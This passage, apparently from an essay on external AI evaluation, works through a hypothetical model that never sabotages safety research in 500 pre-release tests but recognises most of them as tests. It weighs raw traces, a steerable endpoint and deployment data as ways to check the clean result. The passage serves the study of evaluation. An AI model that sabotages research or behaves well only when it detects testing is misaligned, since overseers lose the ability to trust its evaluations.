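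That is a good argument for using both embedded teams and outsiders. An embedded team might discover that a particular phrase in a prompt changes the model's behaviour and publish the phrase, if the developer allows it. Outsiders could then check the effect through an ordinary API. They couldn't check a claim about the model's activations this way, so embedded teams should look for findings that show up in behaviour.

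Keeping tests secret from the developer also limits how much it can help evaluators. After a group now known as METR audited an Anthropic model, the company said it could have helped the auditors find concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer could provide much of this help by giving evaluators more access and information from the start. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows, but their findings would be more independent.

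### A clean result that might mean nothing

Suppose an outside evaluator gives a closed model 500 opportunities to sabotage safety research before its release. The model never does. When the evaluator later shows it the transcripts, though, it identifies nine in ten as tests. The evaluator suspects that it behaved well because it recognised them, and considers four requests:

| Request | What it could add | What it would expose |
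|---|---|---|
| 4,500 more queries | More precise results, and a chance to vary the clues | More of the evaluator's tests |
| Raw reasoning traces | Remarks about testing, and their effect if the evaluator can edit them | Reasoning that a rival could use to train its own model |
| A steerable endpoint | The effect of awareness that the model doesn't mention | Details of the model's internals, and a way to weaken its safeguards |
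| 3,000 transcripts of real use | Behaviour outside tests | Private conversations and the developer's internal work |

If the evaluator repeated the same tests and the model passed them all, 4,500 more queries would lower the highest likely rate of sabotage from about 0.6% to about 0.06%, but only for tests like these. The evaluator would learn more by using the extra queries to add and remove clues that the model is being tested.

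Raw traces are a sensible next request. Suppose 20 of the 500 mention a test. The evaluator could delete the remark from each and have the model continue each trace ten times, giving 200 new endings. If the model commits sabotage in some of them but not in runs with unrelated edits, recognising the test probably helped to prevent it. If the model never commits sabotage, the evaluator has learned something about the remarks but little about the 480 traces without one. A few hundred traces would also be of limited use to a rival trying to copy the model.

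The case for a steerable endpoint is strong when the reasoning traces don't mention testing but the model's behaviour changes with clues that it is being tested. If weakening the model's representation of a test produced 20 cases of sabotage in 500 runs, while steering along unrelated directions produced none, the original clean result would look very unreliable. Another clean result would be less informative, because the model can remain aware of the test despite the steering. The developer should protect the endpoint as carefully as a reduced-safeguard model, since someone could also use it to steer the model away from refusing. The evaluator takes a risk too, because the sentence pairs used to find the steering direction reveal what it thinks gives a test away.

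Deployment data avoids the artificial test but may contain few relevant cases. An unreleased model has no customers, so the transcripts would have to come from the developer's staff. If only 30 of 3,000 transcripts involved safety research and none contained sabotage, the model could still commit sabotage in almost 10% of such work. To reduce the exposure of staff records, the evaluator could search them on the developer's machines and take away only counts and a few redacted examples.

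The evaluator doesn't need all four. If the model commits sabotage when only the clues are changed, the developer already has a reason to delay the release, and activations would mainly help explain the sabotage. If the developer allows only more queries, an evaluator whose contract permits publication can still accurately report that the model committed no sabotage in 500 tests, most of which it could identify as tests.
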